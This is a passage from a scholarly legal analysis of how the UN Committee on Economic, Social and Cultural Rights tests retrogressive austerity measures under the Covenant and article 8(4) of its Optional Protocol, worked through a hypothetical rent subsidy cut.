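For individual complaints, article 8(4) of the Optional Protocol also requires the Committee to "consider the reasonableness of the steps taken" by the state and to bear in mind that the state "may adopt a range of possible policy measures". The article does not mention retrogression or the burden of proof.

Porter (2009), in *The Reasonableness of Article 8(4)*, reconstructs how the negotiators arrived at this wording. Several states, including Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, China and the United States, first tried to keep claims about progressive realisation out of the Protocol. When that failed, they asked for a weaker standard of review. They wanted the text to grant states a "broad margin of appreciation", the kind of latitude European human rights judges allow governments, and to have the Committee ask whether a state's steps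 had been *unreasonable*.

Porter argues that the change from "reasonable" to "unreasonable" would have shifted the burden of proof to claimants by requiring them to show that a policy was unreasonable. Supporters of the Protocol resisted, and the chair dropped "unreasonable" from the next draft. The margin, which became a "margin of discretion" at France's suggestion, stayed in some drafts until the final session in April 2008. On the second-to-last day of that session, the United States was still asking for an assurance that the Committee would not replace a state's policy preference with its own.

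The negotiators drew their compromise from *Grootboom*, a 2000 judgment in which South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the state's housing policy was unreasonable because it made no provision for people with nowhere to live. They took from it the principle that a state can choose among many possible measures. But in the same passage the judges wrote that a court would not ask "whether other more desirable or favourable measures could have been adopted". The retrogression test, by contrast, requires the state to prove that it considered other measures. If article 8(4) imported the whole *Grootboom* approach, the ministry in the rent example could defend 250 as one reasonable policy among many, and nobody would ask about the reserve fund.

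There are good grounds for a narrower reading. The negotiators did not copy the sentence about more desirable measures into the Protocol. *Grootboom* concerned people whom a housing programme had never reached, so the judges had no earlier level of protection to compare with. Article 8(4) also refers to a range of measures for *implementing* the Covenant rights, and it is hard to describe a cut as a way of implementing the right it reduces. Porter's own reading is that the state may choose among policies that comply with the Covenant, which leaves the Committee to decide whether a given policy complies.

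The 2007 statement partly points the same way. In it, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights proposed to judge states' steps by their reasonableness, including whether the state had chosen the option that least restricts Covenant rights. The Committee also put the burden of proof for retrogressive steps on the state. But it promised always to respect states' margin of appreciation, a phrase that negotiators later refused to put in the treaty. Warwick sees article 8(4) as an important reassurance to states but expects the margin, as an extra layer, to cloud the Committee's reasoning.

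In *Ben Djazia and Bellili* the Committee combined the two standards fairly easily. It held that a state that evicts someone without securing alternative housing must show that it took all reasonable measures, and must give the Committee enough information to judge reasonableness under article 8(4). Madrid's authorities had also sold public housing to investment funds at a time of high demand. According to ESCR-Net, a human rights network that made a submission in the case, the Committee found that Spain had not explained the sale or shown how it was justified. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Djazia and Bellili v Spain* describes this as a possible sign that states will now lose if they fail to put their case properly.

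On this approach, the state must still justify its choice, but reasonableness affects how good the justification has to be. This softens the burden somewhat, because it is easier to show that a choice was reasonable than that it was the best one. Spain did not adequately explain the sale, so the Committee did not have to decide what happens when a state gives a respectable explanation and the complainant gives an equally respectable reply.

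## Full justification, necessity and alternatives

In *Ben Djazia and Bellili*, Spain failed to explain why Madrid's authorities had sold public housing. Most governments will at least offer an explanation, and the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has produced two lists of what an explanation should cover. Paragraph 42 of General Comment 19 (2007) lists what the Committee examines when a state cuts social security. The Committee's *Letter dated 16 May 2012 addressed by the Chairperson* (2012) contains the other list, which covers every Covenant right. Ariranga Pillay, who then chaired the Committee, sent the letter to all states parties while many of them were under pressure to adopt austerity programmes.

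### The two lists compared

Paragraph 42 repeats the 1999 test and then adds six factors that the Committee "will look carefully at". Pillay's letter instead sets four requirements that "any proposed policy change or adjustment" has to meet.

| Condition | General Comment 19 (2007) | Letter (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Justified by the Covenant rights as a whole | Yes | Only through the comparison of harm to rights |
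| Full use of maximum available resources | Yes | Recalled as a general duty; tax measures named |
| Comprehensive examination of alternatives | Yes | Implied by necessity |
| Necessary and proportionate | Not in these words | Yes |
| Temporary | No, but a sustained impact counts against the state | Yes, for the period of crisis only |
| Participation of affected groups | Yes | No |
| Independent national review | Yes | No |
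| No unreasonable impact on benefits already acquired | Yes | No |
| No discrimination | Yes | Yes, with steps to reduce inequality |
| Protection of the minimum core | Yes | Yes |
| Burden of proof on the state | Yes | Not mentioned |

Non-discrimination and the minimum core are the only conditions explicit in both lists, and neither applies only to retrogression. For example, a state must also not discriminate when it expands a benefit. The duty to use the maximum available resources also applies beyond retrogression.

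Warwick (2016), in *Socio-economic rights during economic crises*, uses this point to assess how much the letter removed from the older test. He counts about eight factors in the older test and four in the letter. He sets aside two of those four, non-discrimination and the minimum core, as duties that states already had, which leaves only temporariness and necessity.

That count slightly understates what the letter requires. Its requirement on discrimination also obliges a government to take "all possible measures, including tax measures" to support social transfers and to keep disadvantaged people from bearing a disproportionate share of the loss. A government could treat everyone identically and still fail to meet this requirement. But Pillay left out participation, independent review and any protection for benefits that people already receive, and he didn't explain whether his list replaced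 the 2007 one or added to it.

### Which right does the saving serve?

In the rent subsidy example, the government pays 300 a month to 100,000 households. Tax revenue falls in a recession, and the government cuts the subsidy to 240, which saves 6 million a month. Under General Comment 19, it has to justify the cut by reference to the totality of the Covenant's rights. Saying that it had to save 6 million isn't enough, because that doesn't refer to any right. It could instead argue that it would otherwise have closed forty clinics, which weighs the right to health against the right to housing.

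The *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) contains a much narrower version of this condition than the Committee's own wording. Under that version, a state can justify austerity only when factors beyond its control have reduced its resources, and only by taking from better-off people to maintain what more vulnerable people have. A flat cut of 60 for every poor tenant would be hard to justify under the High Commissioner's version unless the clinics' patients were even worse off.

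Governments can easily abuse this condition because money is interchangeable. Suppose the same budget gives the clinics an extra 6 million a month and cuts income tax by 6 million a month. The minister will claim that the rent cut paid for the clinics, but an opponent can claim just as accurately that it paid for the tax cut. Tracing the money can't settle the matter, so a reviewer has to look at the whole budget and ask what the government could have afforded without the tax cut.

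In its 2007 statement on individual complaints, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights listed six criteria for judging a state that blames a lack of money. They are the country's wealth, its economic situation, low-cost options, foreign help, the severity of the alleged breach (especially whether it touched the minimum core), and other serious claims on the state's funds, such as a recent natural disaster or armed conflict. The Committee would apply these criteria country by country.

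For the rent subsidy, the government would produce its revenue accounts to prove the recession and the clinics' accounts to prove the competing claim. It would also have to show how badly losing 60 a month would affect a tenant. If some tenants lost their homes, the breach would be far more severe than if most of them spent less on other things, and the Committee would presumably expect much better evidence that the state lacked the money.

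"Available" resources also include money that a state could raise but has not. The 2014 report to the UN Human Rights Council counts what a state could obtain through reasonable efforts at taxation and international cooperation, and describes borrowing, monetary policy and financial regulation as other ways to find money. A finance ministry therefore can't justify a cut by treating its budget total as fixed and showing that the cut was the only way to stay within it.

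This is in some tension with the freedom that the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights promises to states. In the same 2007 statement, the Committee undertook to respect a state's margin of appreciation to decide the "optimum use of its resources" and to put some demands ahead of others. If the state may rank clinics above rents, it is unclear what the Committee is checking when it asks for justification by reference to all the rights together. Probably the state may choose between Covenant rights, while the Committee checks that the choice really was between those rights and that no more money was available. An income tax cut in the same budget would cast doubt on both points.

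### Necessity

Under ordinary proportionality review, a measure is unnecessary if a milder one would work as well. Pillay defined necessity differently, writing that a policy must be "necessary and proportionate, in the sense that" every alternative, including doing nothing, would do more harm to the Covenant's rights.

Warwick finds two ways to read this requirement. On the strict reading, the state must choose whichever option does least harm to Covenant rights. He objects that this makes the phrase "necessary and proportionate" redundant, because comparing the harms already decides which measure is allowed. On the reading he considers more plausible, a measure must be necessary and proportionate in the context of the economic crisis, with due regard for those rights.

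He prefers the looser reading for three reasons. When the Committee examined Iceland in 2012, it shortened the test to "necessary and proportionate" and dropped the definition. Elsewhere in the letter, Pillay was mainly concerned with balancing rights against the economic situation. And in 2012 the Committee was worried about governments damaging rights unnecessarily, which is a different problem from a government choosing between two policies that are both good for rights.

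The choice of reading would decide many cases. On the looser reading, the ministry can argue that the country must reduce its deficit and that a cut of 60 a month is a proportionate contribution. Warwick thinks the Committee intended this result, but he dislikes it because it lets economic "necessities" override rights. Someone would have to weigh a tenant's housing against an economic benefit as if both could be measured on one scale. He also doubts that anyone could measure what one isolated cut does for an economy. Without figures, the Committee would have to rely on rhetoric, including the slogan that there is no alternative.

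On the strict reading, a deficit matters only for its later effects on rights. The ministry would have to argue, for instance, that lenders would refuse to finance another 6 million a month, that the health service would then fail to pay its staff, and that this would harm people more than the rent cut. Each step is a forecast that others can examine. The ministry still has to compare unlike things, such as 60 a month in rent and a closed clinic, but the Covenant already requires this whenever it justifies a cut by the totality of rights.

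The strict reading seems better, because the words "in the sense that" introduce a definition, and a reader needs a strong reason to set a definition aside. The comparison of harms also does not really displace proportionality. Comparing the cut with other policies serves roughly the same purpose as searching for a milder measure in an ordinary proportionality review, and comparing it with inaction tests whether the cut does more harm than good. Pillay's sentence can therefore be read as a proportionality test that counts only effects on the Covenant's rights.

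Its weakness is the phrase "any other policy". Read literally, the phrase would put a state in breach if there were a single better option, even one nobody had thought of. Pillay also wrote that states have a margin of appreciation when they set economic and social policy, so a fair reviewer would probably compare the policy only with options that were realistically open at the time.

### Examining the alternatives

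Necessity depends on how the alternatives would have turned out, but General Comment 19 also requires officials to have considered them. The state must have introduced the measure "after the most careful consideration of all alternatives", and the Committee asks whether the alternatives were examined comprehensively, with the affected groups taking part.

The word "after" requires a government to consider the alternatives before it makes the cut. A ministry that commissions a study of the options once a complaint arrives can use it to show that the cut was the least harmful choice, but not that anyone considered those options before the vote. A government could therefore be right about the cut and still fail this condition. The rule is defensible, even if it may look like a penalty for poor paperwork, because a government that never looked at the alternatives was right by luck, and the people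 who lost 60 a month had no say in taking that risk.

The UN's wording varies on how far the state must go. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights lists this condition under the heading "exhaustion" of alternative and less restrictive measures, and gives adjustments to tax policy as an example. Examining a tax rise requires a ministry to cost it and give a reason for its decision, whereas exhausting that option presumably requires it to have raised the tax, or to have shown that doing so was impossible or would have done more harm. The text under the heading returns to the phrase "the most careful consideration", so "exhaustion" may be an accident of drafting.

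Everyone seems to agree that alternatives include raising revenue as well as making other cuts. The 2014 report to the UN Human Rights Council specifies "revenue-raising ones", and Pillay mentions tax measures. This matters because finance ministries often receive a savings target and then compare only savings, such as cuts to rent support, school meals and bus fare subsidies, without considering whether to raise revenue instead.

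### The 6 million on file

Imagine that the ministry prepared the following comparison a month before parliament voted.

| Option | Money found each month | Effect on tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Cut every household to 240 | 6 million | Each loses 60 |
| Keep 300 for the poorest 60,000; pay the other 40,000 only 150 | 6 million | 60,000 lose nothing; 40,000 lose 150 |
| End a tax relief for these tenants' landlords and cut every household to 280 | 4 million in tax, 2 million in savings | Each loses 20, plus any rise in rent |
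| Borrow for one year | 6 million | No loss now; 72 million to repay, with interest |
| Do nothing | None | No loss in rent support; clinics close |

To satisfy General Comment 19, the ministry would need this table, dated before the vote, with a reason for rejecting each alternative. It would need the revenue accounts, and proof that the clinics faced closure and received the money. It would also want minutes of meetings where tenants' groups saw the options while they were still open, an estimate of which groups would lose most, and a review by a body independent of the ministry, perhaps the national audit office. Since the Committee weighs the six factors together, the ministry might still meet the test despite one rushed meeting with tenants if the rest of its file were complete.

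Under the letter, the ministry would have to document less about procedure and more about effects. It would need an end date for the cut that is tied to the crisis, a comparison of how much each option harms people's rights, some measure to protect the worst-off tenants, and evidence that nobody falls below basic shelter. It could meet these requirements without consulting any tenants.

The strict reading of necessity becomes demanding when applied to the tax option. On paper, that option costs each household 20 a month, compared with 60 under the cut to 240. The ministry's best reply is that landlords would raise rents to recover the lost relief. If they passed on the entire 4 million, the average household would pay 40 more in rent on top of losing 20, and would be as badly off as under the cut. If they passed on only half, it would lose 40 in total and the tax option would be better. So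 the ministry has to show, with evidence from past tax changes or a study of the rental market rather than an official's hunch, that landlords would pass on practically all of it.

If the ministry rejected the tax option because landlords would campaign against it, the cut fails the letter's test. It would probably also fail under General Comment 19, but for the different reason that a state that forgoes 4 million a month to avoid a political quarrel is not making full use of its available resources, even if it considered the option.

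Borrowing is harder to judge. A loan of 72 million could support the tenants through a short recession at modest cost, but in a long one it might only postpone a larger cut. The ministry would need to set out what lenders would charge and how long it expected revenue to stay low. Reasonable forecasters will disagree about how long that would be, so a reviewer has good grounds for accepting any careful forecast the ministry made at the time.

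A ministry would fail under either list if it offered only a one-page note that the cut is "needed to meet the deficit target", with no other option costed, or if it lowered income tax for the well-off in the same month. The lists could give different results for a permanent cut. If the ministry consulted widely, obtained an independent review and showed that its tax base had shrunk for good, it could justify the cut under General Comment 19. The cut would still fail the letter's first requirement, that it be temporary.

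### Did the letter weaken the test?

Warwick's broader complaint is that the letter turned a rule for all times into an exception for emergencies. Many human rights treaties let a state suspend some duties in a public emergency, which lawyers call derogation. The civil and political Covenant has a clause allowing this, but the economic and social Covenant doesn't, and Warwick thinks this is consistent with its design. States already have flexibility in ordinary times, because they owe only progressive realisation within their resources and because article 4 lets them limit rights to promote the general welfare. In return, the same rules apply in good years and bad. He calls this approach "Business as Usual", a label taken from writing on emergency powers.

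Warwick thinks Pillay's letter is structured like a derogation clause. It starts from a crisis that makes some adjustments "inevitable", requires measures to be temporary, necessary and proportionate, and names a few things that a state may not touch. Warwick calls this "accommodation" and points out that the Committee had previously told states that economic and social rights matter more in an emergency. A government now gets flexibility from the crisis in addition to the flexibility it has under progressive realisation.

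His most practical criticism is that the test is incomplete. Pillay did not define a crisis, so it is unclear whether a state can declare one itself. He also did not explain when a crisis ends, even though the test permits cuts only while it lasts, or provide for anyone to review the measures afterwards. In the rent example, a government could call three years of slow growth a crisis and keep the subsidy at 240 throughout.

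The letter can still reasonably be defended. Pillay was writing to governments in the middle of budget rounds, and a finance official can apply four requirements much more easily than a presumption, three things to prove and six factors. Warwick himself concluded in 2019 that parts of the full doctrine were too intricate for the Committee to use, because it has about six hours to question a state on at least five years of conduct. The letter also gave states a list for health, housing and schooling, whereas the 2007 factors appeared in a comment on social security.

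The letter's test was not weaker than the older one in every respect. It rules out permanent cuts, which General Comment 19 leaves room for. If necessity is read strictly, it also requires a state to show that it chose the least harmful option, whereas the older test mostly asks whether the state chose carefully. Pillay reminded states that they should not breach their obligations, and nothing in the letter withdraws the presumption against retrogression. He signed the letter only on the Committee's behalf, and scholars doubt that such a letter even counts as soft law (rules that carry influence without binding), so it seems unlikely to have repealed a general comment.

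Still, Warwick is right about the safeguards, and the omission of participation and independent review makes the problem worse because outsiders can check those conditions most easily. A tenants' group, for example, knows whether it was invited to a meeting. The letter kept the hardest question, which is whether every other policy would have done more harm. The Committee evidently found the letter useful. By Warwick's count, it reminded ten of the 54 states it examined after May 2012 of the letter or repeated its wording to them.

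### The conditions after 2012

UN bodies soon began to combine the lists. In the 2013 report, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights put the burden of proof on the state and set six criteria for austerity measures: a compelling state interest; necessity, reasonableness, temporariness and proportionality; exhaustion of less restrictive alternatives; non-discrimination; protection of the minimum core; and genuine participation. These criteria restored participation but omitted independent national review.

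In June 2016, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights restated the test in *Public debt, austerity measures and the International Covenant*, a statement on states that borrow on condition that they cut spending. It said that "unavoidable" retrogressive measures should be necessary and proportionate, and it repeated Pillay's definition of those words almost exactly. The statement came after Warwick's article and counts against his looser reading, since the Committee chose to keep a definition it had dropped for Iceland.

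The 2016 statement also changed the time limit. Pillay had allowed measures "covering only the period of crisis", while the statement lets them remain "only insofar as they are necessary". A government can therefore no longer prolong a measure by insisting that the crisis continues, because it has to defend the measure itself. But it is harder to argue about when a measure stopped being necessary than about when a crisis ended, even if that date is disputed. The statement is looser than Pillay's letter in other respects. Pillay wrote that policies "must" meet the conditions, while the Committee wrote "should" and dropped the specific mention of tax measures from the list.

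For social security, the Committee then listed all six factors from General Comment 19, including participation and independent review, as those it examines when states adopt retrogressive measures. So the letter did not displace the 2007 list, at least for the right the list was written for, and a government that cuts a pension has to address both. The position is less clear for cuts to health or education, because the Committee gave social security only as an example ("for instance") and did not say what it examines for other rights.

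The 2016 statement added that both lender and borrower should assess how a loan's conditions will affect human rights before the money arrives. It also requires the borrower to review its policies when the programme ends, so that protection improves along with the economy. If a lender had demanded the cut to 240, the government could not justify it by the loan agreement alone, because accepting a condition that requires an unjustifiable step back would itself violate the Covenant. The government would have to show that it had assessed the effect on tenants before it signed.

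The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights returned to resources in *Tax policy and the International Covenant* (2025). According to Scoop's *Fair And Effective Tax Policies Needed*, it called taxation "a key instrument for mobilizing resources" for these rights and criticised regressive and ineffective tax policies that reduce a state's capacity to fulfil them. Tenants asking why their landlords had kept a tax relief worth 4 million a month could now cite the Committee on taxation as well as on rent.

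## Time limits, non-discrimination, participation and the minimum core

A government can show that it chose the least harmful cut available and still fail the test. The cut may last too long, fall too heavily on one group or leave some people without basic shelter, or the government may have made it without consulting anyone affected. In the rent example, assume the ministry has proved it had to cut the monthly subsidy from 300 to 240 to keep the clinics open.

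### What "only the period of crisis" means

The rule against retrogression had no time limit for its first 22 years. Then, in Pillay's letter, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights required that a cut cover "only the period of crisis". A 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, citing the Committee's findings on Iceland, described the condition as "temporary and short term in nature". A cut that lasts through a ten-year crisis would meet the first condition but not the second.

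To meet the condition, a state needs an end date for the cut, or an event that will end it, and evidence that the crisis continues. That evidence is difficult to provide because, as Warwick points out, the Committee has not explained how to separate a crisis from its effects. Suppose the economy starts growing again in the second year, tax revenue recovers in the fourth and unemployment returns to normal in the sixth. The ministry could name any of these as the end of the crisis. The fourth year seems right, because the ministry justified the cut by a lack of money and its revenue has recovered by then.

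Pillay left open who decides that a crisis is over, so in practice the government decides first, because it writes the budget. Warwick suggests a full general comment that defines an emergency and says whether states or the Committee declare one. He found that the Committee had expressly called only three situations emergencies before 2012 (water in Yemen, housing in Canada and malnutrition in Madagascar's prisons), and that it gave no criteria in any of them.

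The burden of proof helps a little, since a state that relies on a crisis should have to prove that the crisis continues. But the Committee may not examine a state for many years, so a rule in national law would protect tenants better. For example, the statute that cuts the subsidy could provide that the cut lapses once tax revenue returns to its pre-recession level.

### Cuts renewed every year

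A cut that parliament renews each year is formally temporary but can last for years, as with the pay cuts in successive budgets that the Portuguese Constitutional Court reviewed. A reviewer should keep 300 as the baseline until the subsidy returns to that level or the state justifies a permanent change. If the reviewer compared each renewal with the previous year, a renewal at 240 wouldn't count as a step back, because tenants were already receiving 240. Each renewal should also need new evidence, so the ministry couldn't defend the fourth year of the cut with revenue accounts from the first.

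The Committee has continued to scrutinise cuts years after governments made them. In 2016 it recommended that the United Kingdom review austerity policies dating back to 2010 and assess their effects on rights, according to *ICESCR concluding observations 2016, paragraph 19*, a plain-English summary by Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission.

Even a temporary cut can do lasting damage. The *Guiding principles on human rights impact assessments of economic reforms* (2018), drafted by Juan Pablo Bohoslavsky, the UN Human Rights Council's independent expert on foreign debt, therefore require a backward step to be temporary "in nature and effect". If a family loses its home in the second month of a one-year cut, the effect outlasts the measure. To meet this condition, the ministry would need to protect tenants close to eviction, perhaps with an emergency fund.

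### Does the old level have to return?

The texts do not quite require the subsidy to return to 300 after a temporary cut, although one would expect it to. In 2016 the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights asked only that, once a loan programme ends, protection improve "in line with the progress achieved" in the recovery. A ministry could comply by paying 260 in the first year of growth and 280 in the next.

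Gradual restoration is reasonable if revenue recovers gradually. The duty to make progress supplies the missing deadline, because a state that can afford to pay 300 again must move towards full enjoyment as quickly as it can. If rents rose by 10 per cent in the meantime, restoring what tenants had would take 330. None of the texts clearly requires the state to repay the 60 a month that each household lost under a justified cut. But Bohoslavsky asks states to plan ways to prevent, mitigate or redress harm they cannot avoid, including through compensation.

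Warwick objects more basically that a violation does not become acceptable because it ends. He warns that excusing it on this ground would lead to a "law of averages" for human rights, in which good years make up for bad ones. His objection has force if temporariness counts in favour of a cut, but much less if temporariness is only one of several conditions, because a temporary cut that the state can't otherwise justify still fails.

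The time limit does not fit permanent reforms. If a government raises the pension age because people live longer, there is no crisis to wait out, so the reform fails Pillay's first requirement however carefully the government prepared it. Bohoslavsky's principles have the same problem. They apply to long-term processes such as labour market reforms, yet Principle 10 limits every backward step to "the duration of the crisis".

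The time limit could sensibly apply only when a state relies on a crisis. For a permanent reform, a reviewer could use General Comment 19, under which a lasting effect is a reason for closer examination. The Committee's 2016 requirement of continuing necessity is also compatible with this approach. For example, a government could keep a higher pension age while longer lifespans made it necessary, but it would have to check periodically whether they still did.

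### Who bears the cut

Article 2(2) of the Covenant bans discrimination, and article 3 separately guarantees the equal rights of men and women. A cut discriminates directly if its terms single out a protected group, as when a ministry withdraws rent support from one ethnic minority. It discriminates indirectly if its terms are neutral but it disproportionately harms such a group without good reason.

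General Comment 19 covers both direct and indirect discrimination. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights adds that austerity measures must not discriminate "either in intent or effect", so a claimant does not have to prove that the government intended to discriminate. This makes discrimination easier to establish than deliberate retrogression.

An across-the-board cut takes a larger share of income from poorer households, even though it looks fair because everybody loses the same amount. A cut of 60 a month is 10 per cent of income for a household with 600 to live on, but only 4 per cent for a household with 1,500. The High Commissioner also points out that poor people spend a larger share of their income on food and basic services, so they have less other spending to cut.

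In its 2016 statement, the Committee says that low-income families, especially those with children, and the least qualified workers suffer most from job cuts, minimum wage freezes and reductions in social assistance. It thinks this could amount to discrimination on the grounds of social origin or property. It also thinks that higher fees for childcare, preschool and family support fall mainly on women and may set back gender equality.

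If a government raises the contributions needed for a full pension from 30 years to 35, the rule is the same for everyone, but women who stopped paid work to bring up children are more likely to fall short. General Comment 19 tells states to take such periods into account when they design pension formulas, so the government could credit the years spent on childcare.

To meet the condition, a state has to know whom its cuts affect. The guiding principles call for figures broken down by categories including gender, disability, age, region, ethnicity and income. Bohoslavsky also warns that the worst damage usually comes when several decisions hit the same people. A single mother might lose 60 a month in rent support, pay 40 more for childcare and spend 30 more on bus fares. Three ministries could each describe their own cut as modest, and only an assessment of the whole budget would show that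 she loses 130 a month.

The non-discrimination condition could become too strict. Rent support goes only to poor households, so every cut to it falls on the poor. If that alone proved discrimination on the ground of property, no state could ever reduce a benefit for poor people, even though the test is meant to allow some cuts. The Committee avoided this by writing that such measures "potentially" result in discrimination. A better approach is to look at how the government distributed the whole loss and whether it could have asked more of people with higher incomes. If it took 6 million a month from tenants and left tax relief for their landlords in place, it would have to explain that choice.

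Warwick (2019) finds a stricter rule for equality between women and men. He reads the Committee's general comment on that subject to mean that a backward step infringing this equality is a violation the state can't justify. A ministry that had shown why it needed the money would still be in violation if its cut set women back compared with men.

### Genuine consultation

The requirement of genuine participation comes from General Comment 19, and in 2013 the High Commissioner described it as highly relevant to whether a cut is necessary and permissible. This makes sense because tenants may know of an alternative officials have missed, and they know better than officials what losing 60 a month would do to them.

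Under the High Commissioner's standard, people must be able to express their concerns and influence the decision, and they can influence it only before it is made. Suppose the ministry promises its lenders that it will save 6 million on rent support, and a week later invites tenants' groups to a meeting. The groups can discuss whether everybody should lose 60 or the poorest should lose less, but it is too late to propose ending the landlords' tax relief instead. That meeting would not satisfy General Comment 19, because the tenants had no part in examining the alternatives.

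The guiding principles give the fullest account of what a state should do. It should assess a reform's effects on human rights early enough to affect the choice between options, and before concluding an agreement with creditors. The assessment should compare spending cuts with tax increases and measures against tax evasion. The state should give people timely and accessible information about the public finances, and explain its reasons to those whom the reform is likely to affect most. Parliament should debate the measures. For labour reforms, the state should consult trade unions and employers as early as possible.

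It is less clear how much influence people should have. Bohoslavsky wants special efforts to enable women, children and people with disabilities to "co-decide" measures. Read literally, this would give them a share in decisions that parliament normally makes. A more modest reading would require the ministry to publish what it heard and to explain what it changed or why it changed nothing. Without such a record, a reviewer can hardly tell whether the ministry considered what people said.

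Bohoslavsky allows a government that must act under extreme time pressure to publish whatever assessment it can manage before the decision. The government must then explain publicly why it could not do a full assessment, complete one as soon as conditions allow, and promptly remedy the harm that either assessment reveals. This seems a fair compromise for the first budget of a crisis, but it would not excuse the ministry from a full assessment before it renewed the cut the following year.

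A fair objection is that only rich states have the money and trained officials to assess every reform so thoroughly. Bohoslavsky partly answers this by letting the method vary with a country's data and capacity, and by encouraging international help with data collection. The principles also have limited legal force. The Council took note of them "with appreciation" and encouraged governments to consider using them. A state does not breach the Covenant merely by ignoring them, but it will find it harder to prove that it examined the alternatives.

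### Independent review

General Comment 19 (2007) does not specify which body should carry out the independent national review, when, or with what powers. The 2013 report to the Human Rights Council instead requires that independent review be possible and that victims have remedies. Under the 2007 wording, the ministry would want to show that someone had reviewed the cut, whereas under the 2013 wording it might be enough that tenants could have challenged the cut in a court with the power to grant a remedy.

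The guiding principles are more specific about who should assess a reform. The assessor should be independent of the executive and of any creditor, with adequate funding, relevant expertise and the trust of those affected. This rules out the finance ministry's economists but could allow a national audit office that answers to parliament. If the state hires a private consultant, it should set rigorous selection criteria in advance, and it remains responsible for the result.

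A review after the cut takes effect can also test the ministry's forecasts. Suppose the ministry expected 500 evictions and an audit a year later finds 2,000. The ministry may have acted reasonably at first, but if it renews the cut after reading the audit, it knowingly chooses the larger harm. Warwick thinks any later review should focus on discrimination and the minimum core, because necessity and proportionality are so hard to judge.

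### The floor, and whether a state may go below it

Most of the test consists of factors to weigh, but the minimum core is supposed to be fixed. The Committee has not been consistent about this. Its 1990 comment excused states that had exhausted their means. In General Comment 14 (2000), on the right to health, it wrote that adopting "any retrogressive measures incompatible with the core obligations" is a violation. Warwick calls this a "strict liability" approach, meaning that the state's reasons do not matter. The Committee repeated the rule in later comments, including those on water, social security and working conditions.

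Other UN texts are no more consistent, and some of them contain both positions.

| Text | Can a state justify going below the core? |
|---|---|
| General Comment 3 (1990) | Yes, if it made every effort with all its resources |
| General Comment 14 (2000) | Not if a retrogressive measure caused it |
| General Comment 19 (2007) | Paragraph 60 allows the excuse; paragraph 64 treats such measures as violations; paragraph 42 lists loss of the core as one factor among several |
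| Letter (2012) | No; the state must protect the core "at all times" |
| Guiding principles (2018) | The commentary on Principle 9 allows the excuse; Principle 10 does not |

A 2011 report to the UN Human Rights Council takes both positions within two sentences. It says the duty to secure the core is "not dispensed with during times of crisis", but also that a state with demonstrably inadequate resources must show that it made every effort to meet that duty. GI-ESCR uses the strictest definition, under which countries must comply "regardless of their resources".

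General Comment 19 suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. The Committee lists retrogressive measures that breach the core among violations by action, and failure to meet the core among violations by omission. On this reading, the excuse would be open to a state that has never managed to provide basic shelter for everyone, but not to one that takes basic shelter away. This reading explains most of the texts and reflects a moral difference between failing to help people and making them destitute.

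But the distinction fails when a state runs out of money. If a drought halves a poor country's revenue, the government can amend the law to cut food aid, or leave the law alone and let the warehouses empty. People go hungry either way, and it would be odd to condemn only the government that planned ahead. It is also hard to read article 2(1) as demanding the impossible. The better view is probably that a state may go below the core only if it has used everything it could obtain, including foreign help, and has spent it on the core first. Very few states could prove that. The rent ministry could not, because it still had a tax relief to withdraw.

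All of this assumes that someone can identify the core. Warwick doubts it, at least in many cases, and calls the task "a significant challenge". Social security shows why. The Committee describes the core there as a level of benefits that covers the basic necessities. But if a state can't afford this for every risk, such as old age or unemployment, the Committee recommends that it consult widely and select a core group of risks. The core therefore depends partly on what the state can pay for. Pillay's letter also left the state to identify the core itself or use a "social protection floor", as developed by the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency.

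In *Grootboom*, South Africa's Constitutional Court declined to define a minimum core for housing, partly because people's needs vary so much and it lacked the necessary information. The rent example has the same difficulty, because 240 a month may cover a decent room in a small town but very little in the capital. The ministry could set a separate minimum for each region, based on the rent of the cheapest adequate housing there.

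Some cases can be decided without a precise definition of the minimum core. The family in *Ben Djazia and Bellili*, who had slept in their car, were below any plausible standard of basic shelter. The definition matters when a cut pushes tenants into smaller, damper or more crowded rooms. The state and the tenants can then both appeal to the core, and the Committee would have to decide how much crowding the core permits.

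## How the UN Committee has applied the test

The Committee has included the presumption against retrogression in nearly every general comment since 1999, but it seldom applies the presumption when reviewing individual states. Warwick found only nine mentions of the doctrine in the concluding observations from the five years after the 2007–08 financial crisis, when many governments were cutting social spending. He also found that the Committee had never rigorously applied the test to a country's situation.

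That count probably understates how often the Committee criticised cuts, because the Committee didn't always use the doctrine's name. In 2012 it called Spain's higher tuition fees "regressive", a word more often used for taxes that weigh most on the poor. Warwick thinks it is impossible to know whether the Committee meant "retrogressive" in the legal sense. The Committee has also written of a "step backwards", which he thinks softens the criticism because a government can't tell from that phrase whether it has to meet the legal test.

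### Six hours to examine a state

Before an examination, the Committee usually sends the state a list of issues, and the state replies in writing. A delegation then answers questions in Geneva for six hours. Those hours have to cover at least five years of policy on every right in the Covenant.

The list of issues is the obvious place to ask for a justification, because officials still have time to find the documents. Warwick found that the Committee had explicitly asked about retrogressive measures in three of the 207 available lists, those sent to Portugal in 2013, Greece in 2015 and Spain in 2016.

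The Committee asked Portugal and Greece for a general assessment of how the crisis had affected people's rights, including a summary of "possible retrogressive policies and measures" and the principles behind them. It did not remind the governments that they had the burden of proof. Both described their situation in general terms and did not address retrogression.

Spain faced a more pointed question about how far its austerity measures had taken account of the 2012 letter. According to UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Considers the Report of Spain* (2018), Spain's ambassador opened the examination by describing an economic strategy adopted in 2012 and expressing confidence in job creation and strong social protection. These remarks could not show that any particular cut was temporary or necessary, though they may have been a fair defence of the strategy.

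Warwick doubts that the procedure allows the Committee to apply the whole test, because working through its five questions and then the six factors from General Comment 19 would take several exchanges with a very cooperative state.

### Ireland's seven-year wait

States are supposed to report every five years. Among OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, Warwick found an average of 9.7 years between the two most recent examinations, and the shortest gap was 5.5 years. On average, five years and one month passed between the start of a member's recession and the Committee's findings. Since 2013 the Committee has counted the five years from the last examination, so a state that reports late also postpones its next deadline.

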